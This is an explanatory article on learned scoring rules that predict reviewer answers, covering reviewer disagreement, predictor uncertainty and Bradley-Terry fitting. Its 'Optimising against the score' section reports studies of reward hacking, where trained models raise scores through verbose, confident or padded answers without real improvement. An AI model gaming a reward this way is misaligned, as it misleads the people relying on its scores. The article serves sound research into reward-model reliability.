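# Using predicted reviewer uncertainty and disagreement in learned scoring rules

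## How a score is built from predicted reviewer answers

A learned scoring rule is a function, fitted to human judgements, that gives a number to each output of an AI system, such as a chatbot's reply or a summary. Developers use these scores to compare systems, choose among candidate replies, and train language models, which produce far more outputs during training than people could rate. For some scoring rules, a model first predicts how human reviewers would answer a set of questions about the output, such as whether it is accurate or whether its advice is safe to follow. A learned function then combines the predicted answers into one score.

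In symbols, the first model (the answer predictor) gives predicted answers q1 to qK, one for each of K questions. The scoring function f then gives the score:

s = f(q1, ..., qK)

Developers fit f to overall human judgements, which are either ratings of whole outputs or choices of the better output in a pair. They adjust f until s agrees with those judgements as closely as possible. The simplest f is a weighted sum of the answers, but f can also be a small neural network.

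Each q is usually a point prediction, meaning a single number such as the mean answer. Suppose ten reviewers rate two responses on whether their advice is safe to follow, from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). Response A gets ten 3s, and response B gets five 1s and five 5s. Both average 3, so an answer predictor that forecasts the mean perfectly gives q = 3 for each. If the predictions for the other questions also match, f must give A and B the same score, although half the reviewers put B at the bottom of the scale. The predictor could instead give f the predicted share of reviewers choosing each answer, or add a measure of the uncertainty in its forecast. The choice of what to give f, and how f uses it, affects both the accuracy of the score and how easily a trained system can exploit the score.

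### Scoring in one step

In the more common design, a reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score directly, without first predicting reviewers' answers to questions. The model is usually a language model with an added final layer that produces one number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one.

The link between pairs and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a reviewer preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

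P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Some versions, including the one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), divide the difference in reward by a noise scale. The larger the scale, the less a given difference affects the choice.

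A one-step reward model can use anything in the text that predicts preference, including accidental patterns in the training data, and its single number doesn't show which features produced it. With a two-step score, a person can read the predicted answers and see which of them lowered the score. The drawback is that f can use only the answers to the questions someone chose to ask.

### Systems that score in two steps

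An early example is the compositional preference model, introduced by Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They prompted a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and bias. They added the response's length as a fourteenth feature and put all the features on a common scale. They then fitted a logistic regression that uses the differences between two responses' features to predict which response people preferred. The result is a Bradley-Terry model in which r is a weighted sum of the features. It has only 14 weights to learn, while a fine-tuned reward model has billions of parameters.

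Go and colleagues compared the compositional model with a standard reward model that used the same language model, Flan-T5-XL, and the same preference data. Each scorer chose the best of 16 responses, and a different language model, Claude 2, compared that choice with a randomly picked response. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the compositional model's choice won 74% of the time and the standard model's 59%. Splitting the judgement into features explains little of that gap. The helpfulness rating alone won 71% of the time, within the margin of error of the full set of features. Most of the advantage seems to have come from asking a capable language model for a rating instead of training a reward model on a modest number of comparisons.

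Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tried more flexible scoring functions. Ten language-model judges, each with its own written rubric, scored 2,000 prompt-and-answer pairs for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. A language model played 14 personas, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each pair, the researchers used the overall rating from one randomly chosen persona as the target. They measured success by R², the share of variation in the target ratings that a method accounts for.

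| How the ten judges' scores become one score | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges, rescaled by a fixed rule | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Generalised additive model (a sum of one fitted curve per judge) | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The learned functions scored 0.58, and the scaled mean scored 0.50. But Sprejer and colleagues describe their linear regressions as refits of the simple mean and of the best single judge. If that description is right, more than half of the improvement came from fitting the scale properly rather than from anything the network learned about how the qualities combine.

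Changing the target mattered more than the choice of function. R² rose to about 0.69 when the researchers used the average of all 14 personas as the target instead of one random persona. In the ten-reviewer example, a randomly drawn reviewer gives response B a 1 or a 5, and no function of the response can predict which, but the average is always 3. Part of a scoring function's apparent error is therefore variation between raters, which no point prediction could capture.

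Both systems use language models' ratings instead of predictions trained on reviewers' answers to individual questions. The multi-judge system also simulates its human labels, so its R² measures how well some language models predict another's labels. Neither result shows how well the design works on people.

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) provide some of that evidence in *LLM-Rubric*. They had 24 professional annotators answer nine questions about conversations with a technical-support assistant, including one that rated overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. A language model answered the same questions, and they trained a small network to predict each annotator's ratings from the model's full probability distributions over the possible answers. On 223 real conversations, the language model's own satisfaction rating had a typical error of 0.90 points, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing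 the average. The network, using the model's answers to all nine questions, had an error of 0.42.

Hashemi and colleagues then also gave the network the annotator's true answers to the other eight questions. The correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction rose from 0.35 to 0.72. Some of this increase may reflect personal rating habits, since the same person gave those answers and the satisfaction rating. Even so, the increase suggests that more accuracy is lost in the first step, where the language model mispredicts the reviewer's answers, and that a better f would recover only part of that loss.

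f can still have the wrong form. A weighted sum lets a high rating for clarity make up for a low one for safety, which does not fit a reviewer who rejects all unsafe advice. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that a better answer to one question never lowers the overall rating. They prove that for some functions of this kind, every linear model has an error comparable to that of random guessing. The problem is milder in real ratings. On hotel reviews, their more flexible method cut the avoidable error by up to 69% compared with linear regression, but the avoidable error was small relative to the noise in the ratings.

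### Optimising against the score

A score that predicts human judgement well on ordinary outputs can fail once a system starts searching for outputs that score highly. The simplest such search is best-of-n: sample n responses, score them all and keep the highest. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself, raising the probability of responses that scored well. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty during this training, so that the model maximises

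average score − λ × KL

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from that of the starting model, and λ sets the price of moving. Best-of-n shifts the distribution too, by log n − (n − 1)/n on the usual formula. That comes to about 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256, so even a large n searches fairly close to the starting model.

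Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, means raising a score by exploiting errors in the score, without real improvement. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* gives the example of verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. In a typical run, the training reward keeps rising while results on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

Measuring this with people is expensive because every stage of optimisation needs new human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a substitute that later work has widely copied. One large reward model, the gold model, stands in for human judgement and labels pairs of responses. The researchers train smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels, then optimise against a proxy and score the results with the gold model at each stage. In the paper, a gold model with 6 billion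 parameters labelled 100,000 pairs, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and declines from there. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

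If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent random error, picking the highest score selects partly for errors that happen to raise the score. When the reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. The proxy therefore overestimates the reward of the chosen output, but this effect alone never makes the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

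The KL penalty did not fix this in their experiments. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. As they raised the number of labelled comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score that optimisation could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. More data therefore delays reward hacking, but with steeply diminishing returns.

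The gold design also simplifies human labeling. Gao and colleagues had the gold model always mark the higher-scoring response as preferred, so their labels contain no disagreement like the split over response B. Aouad and colleagues ran a second version with labels drawn at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them. The growth pattern held, though the fit was slightly looser. Experiments with a gold model also cannot detect cases where human labels differ from what people want.

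Most of the evidence on uncertainty and reward hacking comes from one-step reward models like these. Applying it to the two-step design is an inference, because a scoring function adds its own errors and receives only the predicted answers, not the output itself. Pessimistic scoring, which lowers the score where the predictor is unsure, has the same limitation.

Go and colleagues tested what happens when a score built from separate ratings is used to select responses. They trained their compositional model and a standard reward model on labels from a gold model. They then used each trained model to pick the highest-scoring of n responses, with n up to 256, and checked whether the average gold score rose with the trained model's own average score as n grew. For the compositional model built on Flan-T5, the rank correlation between the two averages was 0.93 on each of two datasets. For the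 standard model, it was 0.67 on one and 0.06 on the other. A version that used GPT-3.5 for the ratings reached 0.98 or more, but only for n up to 16, where selection puts little pressure on the score. A high correlation means that the two averages tended to rise together, but the gap between them still widened with n for every method.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a design similar to the two-step one under full reinforcement learning, which is a harder test. A language model, the grader, decided whether a response met each item on a checklist, and preset weights, rather than a learned f, combined the decisions into a reward. With a weak grader, the reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models levelled off. On medical questions, the share of newly credited items that the whole panel rejected rose from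 39% to 65% over training. With a stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A checklist can mislead even when it is graded accurately. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel judged the trained model better than the original on 86% of prompts when it used the checklist, but judged the original better on 78% without it. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded including something, and the trained model had become more complete, but also wordier and less accurate. Knowing how unsure an answer predictor is could help when the grader gets the answers wrong, but not when the answers are right and the questions leave out something that matters.

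## Reviewer disagreement and predictor uncertainty

An answer predictor might forecast a 50% chance that a reviewer would call a response's advice safe. Reviewers may be evenly divided on that response, or nearly all may agree but the predictor doesn't know enough to forecast their answer. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous even to doctors, or clear to them but not to the model.

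Reviewer disagreement is the variation in answers among reviewers who see the same output. If a share p of all reviewers would answer yes to a yes/no question, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and zero when everyone agrees. Predictor uncertainty is the predictor's lack of knowledge about p. Reviewer disagreement is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and predictor uncertainty is usually called epistemic uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the answer given the model's inputs, and counts all other uncertainty as epistemic.

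### Splitting the variance

A single forecast of 0.5 cannot show which of the two is present. A common remedy is to train several predictors separately and treat each forecast as one plausible value of p. The law of total variance then splits the total in two:

total variance = average variance within each predictor's forecast + variance between the predictors' mean forecasts

For a yes/no question, write p₁, p₂ and so on for the predictors' forecasts and m for their mean. The law becomes:

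m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − m)²

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, use the variance within forecasts to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the variance between them to measure epistemic uncertainty. Two sets of five predictors show how this works:

| Five forecasts | Within forecasts (disagreement) | Between forecasts (predictor uncertainty) | Total |
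|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.128 | 0.25 |

Both sets have a mean of 0.5. In the second set, four forecasts have a variance of 0.09 and the fifth has a variance of 0.25, so the average variance is 0.122. The first four each lie 0.4 from the mean and the fifth lies on it, so the variance between forecasts is (4 × 0.16)/5 = 0.128.

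The law of total variance also works for ratings from 1 to 5, using each predictor's mean rating and variance. If every predictor forecast the ratings of responses A and B perfectly, reviewer disagreement would be 0 for A and 4 for B, and predictor uncertainty would be 0 for both. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out that variance makes less sense for answers without a numerical scale. For those answers, researchers often use entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the possible answers.

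The share of uncertainty due to disagreement depends on the measure used. For the second set of forecasts, it is 49% of the total variance but 58% of the total entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the measure should match how errors will be penalized. Variance fits a point prediction penalized by squared error, and entropy fits a predicted distribution with a logarithmic penalty.

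### Hard cases

The law splits the predictors' forecasts, so it measures real disagreement only if those forecasts reflect how reviewers would answer. Even then, it can be unclear what the disagreement consists of.

Suppose half the reviewers read "Is this advice safe?" as a question about healthy adults, and the other half as a question about everyone. Their answers may split even if they agree on every fact about the response. More training data would not remove the split, so it counts as reviewer disagreement. Clearer wording might remove it, but the predictor would then predict answers to a different question.

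Careless reviewers add variation to the answers even when opinions don't differ. If every careful reviewer says yes but a fifth of reviewers answer at random, 10% of the answers will be no, and the variance will be 0.09, all of which the formula counts as disagreement. Asking the same reviewers again would help identify careless answers, because random answers change more often than settled opinions.

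*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models a reviewer's choice between two responses by multiplying the difference in reward by a "rationality" scale that depends on facts about the reviewer. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At zero, the reviewer is equally likely to choose either response, and below zero, the reviewer tends to pick the worse one. The choices depend only on the product of the scale and the reward difference, so Liu and colleagues must fix part of the scale in advance to estimate the two separately.

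A missing fact about the reviewers is harder to classify. Suppose half of all reviewers are nurses, every nurse calls a response unsafe, and everyone else calls it safe. The variance is 0.25 if the predictor isn't given the reviewer's job, and zero if it is. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a dice roll, which is random until someone measures every relevant physical quantity.

Whether the nurse case shows reviewer disagreement or predictor uncertainty depends on how the developer recruits panels. If each panel is a random mix, 0.5 is the correct forecast and the variation is reviewer disagreement. If a single panel, all nurses or all non-nurses, rates every response, its members will agree with one another, and a forecast of 0.5 reflects the predictor's ignorance about which panel it is. Errors from this kind of ignorance also tend to occur together. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009),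 in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make seemingly separate events depend on one another. Likewise, a predictor that assumes the wrong panel will make similar mistakes on many responses, and averaging over those responses will not cancel them.

Small panels can hide disagreement. If a population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, three reviewers drawn from it at random will all agree a quarter of the time. A panel this small gives only a noisy estimate of p, the share of the population that would answer yes, and more reviewers would improve that estimate. The average answer of a future three-person panel would still have a variance of 0.25/3, or about 0.083, even for a predictor that knew p exactly.

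The split can fail completely on an output unlike anything in the training data. If all five predictors forecast 0.5, the formula gives 0.25 for disagreement and zero for predictor uncertainty, even if none had relevant evidence. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that successful training can produce this result. In one of the paper's simulated problems, all the available data come from one region, and a hidden coin flip decides whether 10% or 90% of labels in another region are yes. The correct split in the second region is 0.09 for disagreement and 0.16 for predictor uncertainty. But 0.5 is the best single forecast across many such problems, so every well-trained predictor moves towards it.

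Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem and measured uncertainty with entropy. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout, but their estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Young proves that more data from the familiar region would never reduce the true uncertainty, whereas a few labels from the unfamiliar region would remove most of it. Reducing a predictor's uncertainty can therefore require different data rather than more data of the same kind.

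### Separating the two in practice

The most direct way to separate reviewer disagreement from predictor uncertainty is to collect more than one rating of the same output. Suppose a predictor forecasts a 50% chance of a yes for each output in a set. If reviewers divide evenly on every output, two randomly chosen reviewers of the same output will differ half the time. If reviewers are unanimous on each output, with half the outputs getting yes and half getting no, two reviewers of the same output will never differ. With only one rating per output, both cases produce the same data, half yes and half no, so the predictor looks well calibrated in both.

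The average disagreement, p(1 − p), is half the rate at which pairs of reviewers differ. The rest of the variance is predictor uncertainty. If the true shares across these outputs followed the second set of forecasts, pairs would differ 24.4% of the time, so the average disagreement would be 0.122. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two independent ratings per item are enough for a variance-type measure. Their guarantee covers the average over all items with the same prediction, not the disagreement about any particular item.

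*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses paired ratings to train a model to forecast one person's answer, then a second person's answer given the first. If the model can already determine p, the first answer adds no information. Otherwise, that answer should change the model's forecast. With true shares like the second set of forecasts, one yes should raise the forecast for the next reviewer from 0.5 to 0.756. Multiplying that increase by the original forecast gives 0.5 × 0.256 = 0.128, the same predictor uncertainty as before. On a set of images that people found ambiguous, this method gave better-calibrated estimates than the existing methods tested.

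A second approach is to add training data and see whether the forecasts improve. If they do, some of the earlier error came from a lack of knowledge. If they don't, the cause may be reviewer disagreement, but it may also be slow learning, new data from the wrong region (as in Young's example), or a predictor that is too simple. *JUCAL* (2026) describes linear models applied to a highly non-linear problem, where an ensemble counts part of its own error as aleatoric uncertainty. More data will not fix this, but a more flexible model can.

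Developers can also set aside some reviewers' answers for testing. If the predictor forecasts q and the true share is p, its expected squared error against one reviewer is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25 whatever the value of p, the probability that a reviewer says yes. If 90% of reviewers say yes, 0.09 of that error comes from disagreement and 0.16 from a bad forecast. To separate the two, the developer needs several held-out answers per output, rather than one, to estimate p. Over many outputs, the developer can then check whether the predictor's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors.

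Standard methods often separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty poorly. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a comparison of 12 methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) used photographs of faces that several people had labelled by emotion. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.657 with the labellers' disagreement, and the epistemic estimate's correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.586.

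Training directly on disagreement helps a model estimate aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests a design close to two-step scoring, in which a model predicts human-readable concepts before it makes a final prediction. The correlation for the model's aleatoric estimate was 0.785 when training included labels of annotator disagreement, and 0.523 without any annotator labels. The epistemic estimate barely changed.

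Comparisons between responses provide weaker evidence about disagreement than separate ratings do. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that give each response a mean reward and a variance, which represents differences between reviewers. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the disagreement. The paper proves that it can be determined by adding two yes/no labels per response, one for whether its quality passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. A two-step system that asks reviewers about each output separately can collect such labels directly.

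### Whether the split is well defined

Some researchers object that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling choice, not a fact about the world. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatoric if not. On that view, the variation between nurses and other reviewers changes from aleatoric to epistemic when a developer thinks of recording reviewers' jobs. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives an example from reward models. The standard Bradley-Terry model treats each response's reward as fixed and only the reviewer's choice as random, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Other models add random variation to the reward itself, which makes some of that uncertainty aleatoric.

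The definitions can also contradict each other. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a predictor that has narrowed p to two values, zero or one. Its epistemic uncertainty is highest when measured by how far apart the remaining values are, but close to zero when measured by how many remain. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them for. They propose starting from a particular decision, then asking how much loss to expect and how far new data would reduce that loss.

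These objections matter less once a developer has specified the question, the population of reviewers and what those reviewers see. The share p is then a property of that population that a large enough panel could measure. Predictor uncertainty still depends on the model and its training data, so an estimate of it describes the particular predictor as well as the output.

The main defence of the split is that it helps a developer decide whether to collect more data. If a decision depends only on how one more reviewer would answer, both sets of five forecasts give the same 50% chance and should lead to the same choice. But if the developer can collect more data, the two sets should lead to different actions. For the second set, labels on similar outputs could bring the forecasts closer together. If reviewers really do divide evenly, more labels will only confirm it, and the developer has to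 reword the question, decide whose answers should count or pass the case to a person. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen similarly argue that the categories are useful because they show which uncertainties a modeller could reduce. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing* applies the same idea to images of faces. Its system defers ambiguous expressions and rejects images unlike its training data. A single threshold on total uncertainty could not tell these cases apart.

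## When a single predicted answer loses information the score needs

The shape of the scoring function f determines whether reviewer disagreement affects the score. A developer can average the reviewers' answers and score the average, or score each reviewer's answers and average the scores. A point prediction allows only the first calculation. The second gives the expected score, which is the right target if the score should reflect how individual reviewers would judge the response.

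### Linear scores

Suppose f is a weighted sum of one reviewer's answers a1 to aK, with weights w0 to wK. Writing E for the average over reviewers, the expected score is

E[s] = w0 + w1 E[a1] + ... + wK E[aK]

The right-hand side is f applied to the mean answers, so the two calculations agree. Accurate mean predictions give the correct expected score, and a predicted distribution adds nothing. This holds however widely reviewers disagree, and whether or not their answers to different questions are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. If the safety question has a weight of 2, responses A and B from the ten-reviewer example both get an average of 6 from it, A from ten 6s and B from five 2s and five 10s.

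Predictor uncertainty likewise doesn't affect the expected score. If the mean answer is equally likely to be 2 or 4, a prediction of 3 still gives the correct value.

The result applies to the mean but not to other point predictions. If six reviewers answer 1 and four answer 5, the most common answer is 1 but the mean is 2.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most likely rating with the mean when language models rated responses from 1 to 9. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with the better one marked, GPT-4o's most likely rating was 84.0% accurate and its probability-weighted mean rating was 88.0% accurate. Ties explain much of the gap. The most likely rating was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and the mean identified the better response in 72% of those. Hashemi and colleagues found a similar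 difference on real conversations, where the language model's most likely satisfaction rating had a typical error of 1.19 points, against 0.90 for its mean.

### Curved scores, thresholds and vetoes

Now suppose each reviewer's score is −(5 − a)², so that the penalty grows faster the further an answer falls below 5. The mean answer to the safety question is 3 for both responses, which gives −(5 − 3)² = −4 for each. Scoring the reviewers one at a time gives a different result:

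| | Score from the mean answer | Average of the reviewers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Response A (ten 3s) | −4 | −4 |
| Response B (five 1s, five 5s) | −4 | (−16 + 0)/2 = −8 |

For this rule the gap is exactly the variance of the answers:

E[−(5 − a)²] = −(5 − mean)² − variance

The variance is 0 for A and 4 for B, so f needs only the mean and the variance.

The gap is an instance of Jensen's inequality. A function f is concave if its graph bends downwards, so that a line between any two points on the graph never rises above it. B's expected score is the midpoint of the line from f(1) = −16 to f(5) = 0, which is below the graph at 3. For any concave f, the score at the mean answer is at least the expected score. For a convex f, whose graph bends upwards, it is at most the expected score. The size of the gap is roughly half the curvature of f (its second derivative) times the variance, so the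 gap is small if f is nearly straight or reviewers mostly agree.

Some scoring rules favour items that reviewers disagree about. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that lawyers searching for relevant documents might score each document by the highest rating any trusted judge would give it, so that they review everything at least one judge would consider relevant. If two documents had the same mean rating, the one the judges disagree about more would then usually rank higher.

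When approval depends on a threshold, the mean answer can underestimate or overestimate how many reviewers approve. Suppose reviewers approve a response only if their safety answer is at least 4. The mean of 3 implies that nobody approves of B, but half the reviewers do. If the threshold is 3, the mean implies that everyone approves, but still only half do.

A veto is a threshold with severe consequences. Suppose a response scores zero if any reviewer answers 1 on safety. For one response, half the reviewers answer 2 and half answer 4. For another, one in eight answers 1, one in eight answers 5, and the rest answer 3. Both sets of answers have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, but only the second includes any vetoes, so f needs the share of reviewers who would answer 1.

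The rule may also depend on how the whole population of reviewers would respond. For example, it may block a response if more than 70% of them would object. The two sets of five forecasts compared earlier give the same predicted distribution for a single reviewer, with a 50% chance of objecting. But if each forecast is equally likely to be the true share of reviewers who would object, the rule will not block a response whose forecasts are all 50%, while it has a 40% chance of blocking one with forecasts of 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%. For this rule, f needs a measure of predictor uncertainty as well as the predicted distribution.

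### Objections from the same reviewers

Even a perfect prediction of how reviewers' answers to each question are distributed can leave out information the score needs about how those answers overlap. Suppose five of ten reviewers object to a response's safety and five object to its accuracy. The distributions for the two questions are the same whether five people made both objections or two separate groups of five made one each.

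| | Same five reviewers | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of objections per reviewer | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewers who object to both | 50% | 0% |
| Reviewers who object to at least one | 50% | 100% |

Suppose a response has a 50% chance of drawing an objection on each of two questions. In the first case, the same half of reviewers objects on both questions. In the second, every reviewer objects on exactly one. The average linear score is the same in both cases because each question's distribution of answers is the same. If reviewers reject a response only when they have both objections, half reject it in the first case and nobody does in the second. If one objection is enough, half reject it in the first case and everyone does in the second.

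Write x = 1 if a reviewer objects to safety and y = 1 if the reviewer objects to accuracy, with 0 otherwise. The share who object to both is

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + covariance of x and y

The covariance is 0.25 if the same five object and −0.25 if the groups are separate. Treating the answers as independent sets the covariance to zero and gives 25%, which is wrong in both cases.

Predicting whole sets of answers solves this but requires far more data. Nine questions with four possible answers each have 4⁹ = 262,144 possible sets of answers, whereas nine separate distributions need only 27 free numbers. Hashemi and colleagues' network treats a judge's answers to different questions as independent given the text, although they note that the judge's mood, for example, could link the answers. But the network makes separate forecasts for each judge, so averaging over judges preserves links that come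 from lasting differences between people, such as a strict judge's low ratings on every question.

### Fitting a score to pooled comparisons

The examples so far assume that the developer knows the right f. If the developer instead fits f to judgements, the type of judgement affects how the score combines answers from reviewers who disagree.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies Bradley-Terry training when the choices depend on something missing from the data, such as who the reviewer was. It proves that the fitted rewards then rank options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count here is the average probability that a reviewer prefers it to another option. Developers might hope for a ranking by expected utility instead, meaning the average value of each option to the reviewers.

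The proof uses the condition for the best fit. Leaving aside a small correction that keeps the rewards from growing too large, every option must satisfy

total of its predicted win rates = total of its actual win rates

with both totals taken over all the other options. Raising an option's reward raises its predicted win rate against every other option. An option with more actual wins must therefore end up with a higher reward.

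An example from the paper, rewritten here for ten reviewers, shows the two rankings coming apart:

| Option | Value to reviewers 1–6 | Value to reviewers 7–9 | Value to reviewer 10 | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Six out of ten reviewers prefer X to Y, and six prefer X to Z. Four prefer Y to X, but nine prefer Y to Z, so Y has a higher average win rate than X. Solving the condition above gives Y a reward about 0.15 higher than X's. A system that maximises the reward would choose Y, although X is worth more than twice as much on average. The model also gives Y a 54% chance of beating X, although 60% of reviewers prefer X.

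A comparison shows which option a reviewer prefers but not by how much, so preferring an option worth 10 to one worth 3 counts no more than preferring an option worth 3 to one worth 2. Suppose one option is worth 0 to every reviewer, and a second is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest. Reviewers split evenly, but the second option is better on average. If the second option is instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, reviewers still split evenly, but it is now worse on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of cases to prove that no training method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from comparisons alone.

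The two rankings agree if each option's value varies independently around its average and the variation has the same distribution for every option, such as a normal distribution with the same variance. This condition fails when reviewers agree about one response but are divided over another, as they are with A and B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot whose mostly wealthy users slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Borda count favours leaving the information out, although the poorer students need it badly. But Borda count is not always the worse rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, because a small group with very strong views could then decide the outcome.

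The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any reward to any option. A weighted sum of a few answers is less flexible, so its ranking may not follow Borda count exactly. But giving f predicted distributions would not restore the information missing from the comparisons. Overall ratings can preserve that information, because a least-squares fit to individual utilities recovers their average. This requires a rating of 4 to mean the same thing from every reviewer, and the annotators in Hashemi and colleagues' study used their four-point scale very differently from one another. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of utilities for each response. They tested this method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

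### Fitting f to real or predicted answers

A developer can fit f to reviewers' real answers or to the predictor's forecasts of them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested both options in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), using models that predict human-readable features and base the final answer only on those predictions. On knee X-rays with ten features, such as bone spurs, the typical error in grading arthritis was 0.435 when they fitted the second step to real features and 0.418 when they fitted it to predicted ones. On bird photographs, the error rates were 24.0% and 24.3%. Both differences are within the variation between training runs.

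The order reversed on the X-rays when Koh and colleagues replaced all the predicted features with real ones at test time. A second step fitted to real features then did better. Fitting f to real answers may therefore suit a system in which people often correct the predictor.

With a linear f and perfect mean predictions, the choice would not matter. Individual answers would differ from the predictions, but those differences would average out. The trouble comes from errors in the predictions themselves, which statisticians study as errors in variables. Suppose each prediction equals the true mean answer plus an unrelated error. If f uses one answer, the weight fitted to predictions is

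fitted weight = true weight × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true mean answers across outputs and E is the variance of the errors. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) gives two cases. If the typical error is a third of the spread in the true values, the weight shrinks by 10%. If the two are equal, it shrinks by half.

For scoring, the smaller weight is an advantage. If the predictor's errors vary as much as the true mean answers do, a response predicted to be 2 points above average has a true mean answer only about 1 point above average. A function fitted to real answers would give full credit for the predicted 2 points, while one fitted to predictions discounts them. The discount is right only for outputs like those used in fitting. If a trained system moves towards outputs on which the predictor makes larger errors, the discount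 will be too small.

However, the smaller weight is a misleading measure of what reviewers value. In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) re-examined a study of speeches in the German parliament that used a model's estimate of how gendered the language was. Correcting for errors in that estimate made most of the measured effects 50–100% larger. Their correction produces several estimates of the same quantity from separate parts of the data, then calculates the weight from what the estimates have in common. It fails if the estimates share errors, as two answer predictors built on the same language model might.

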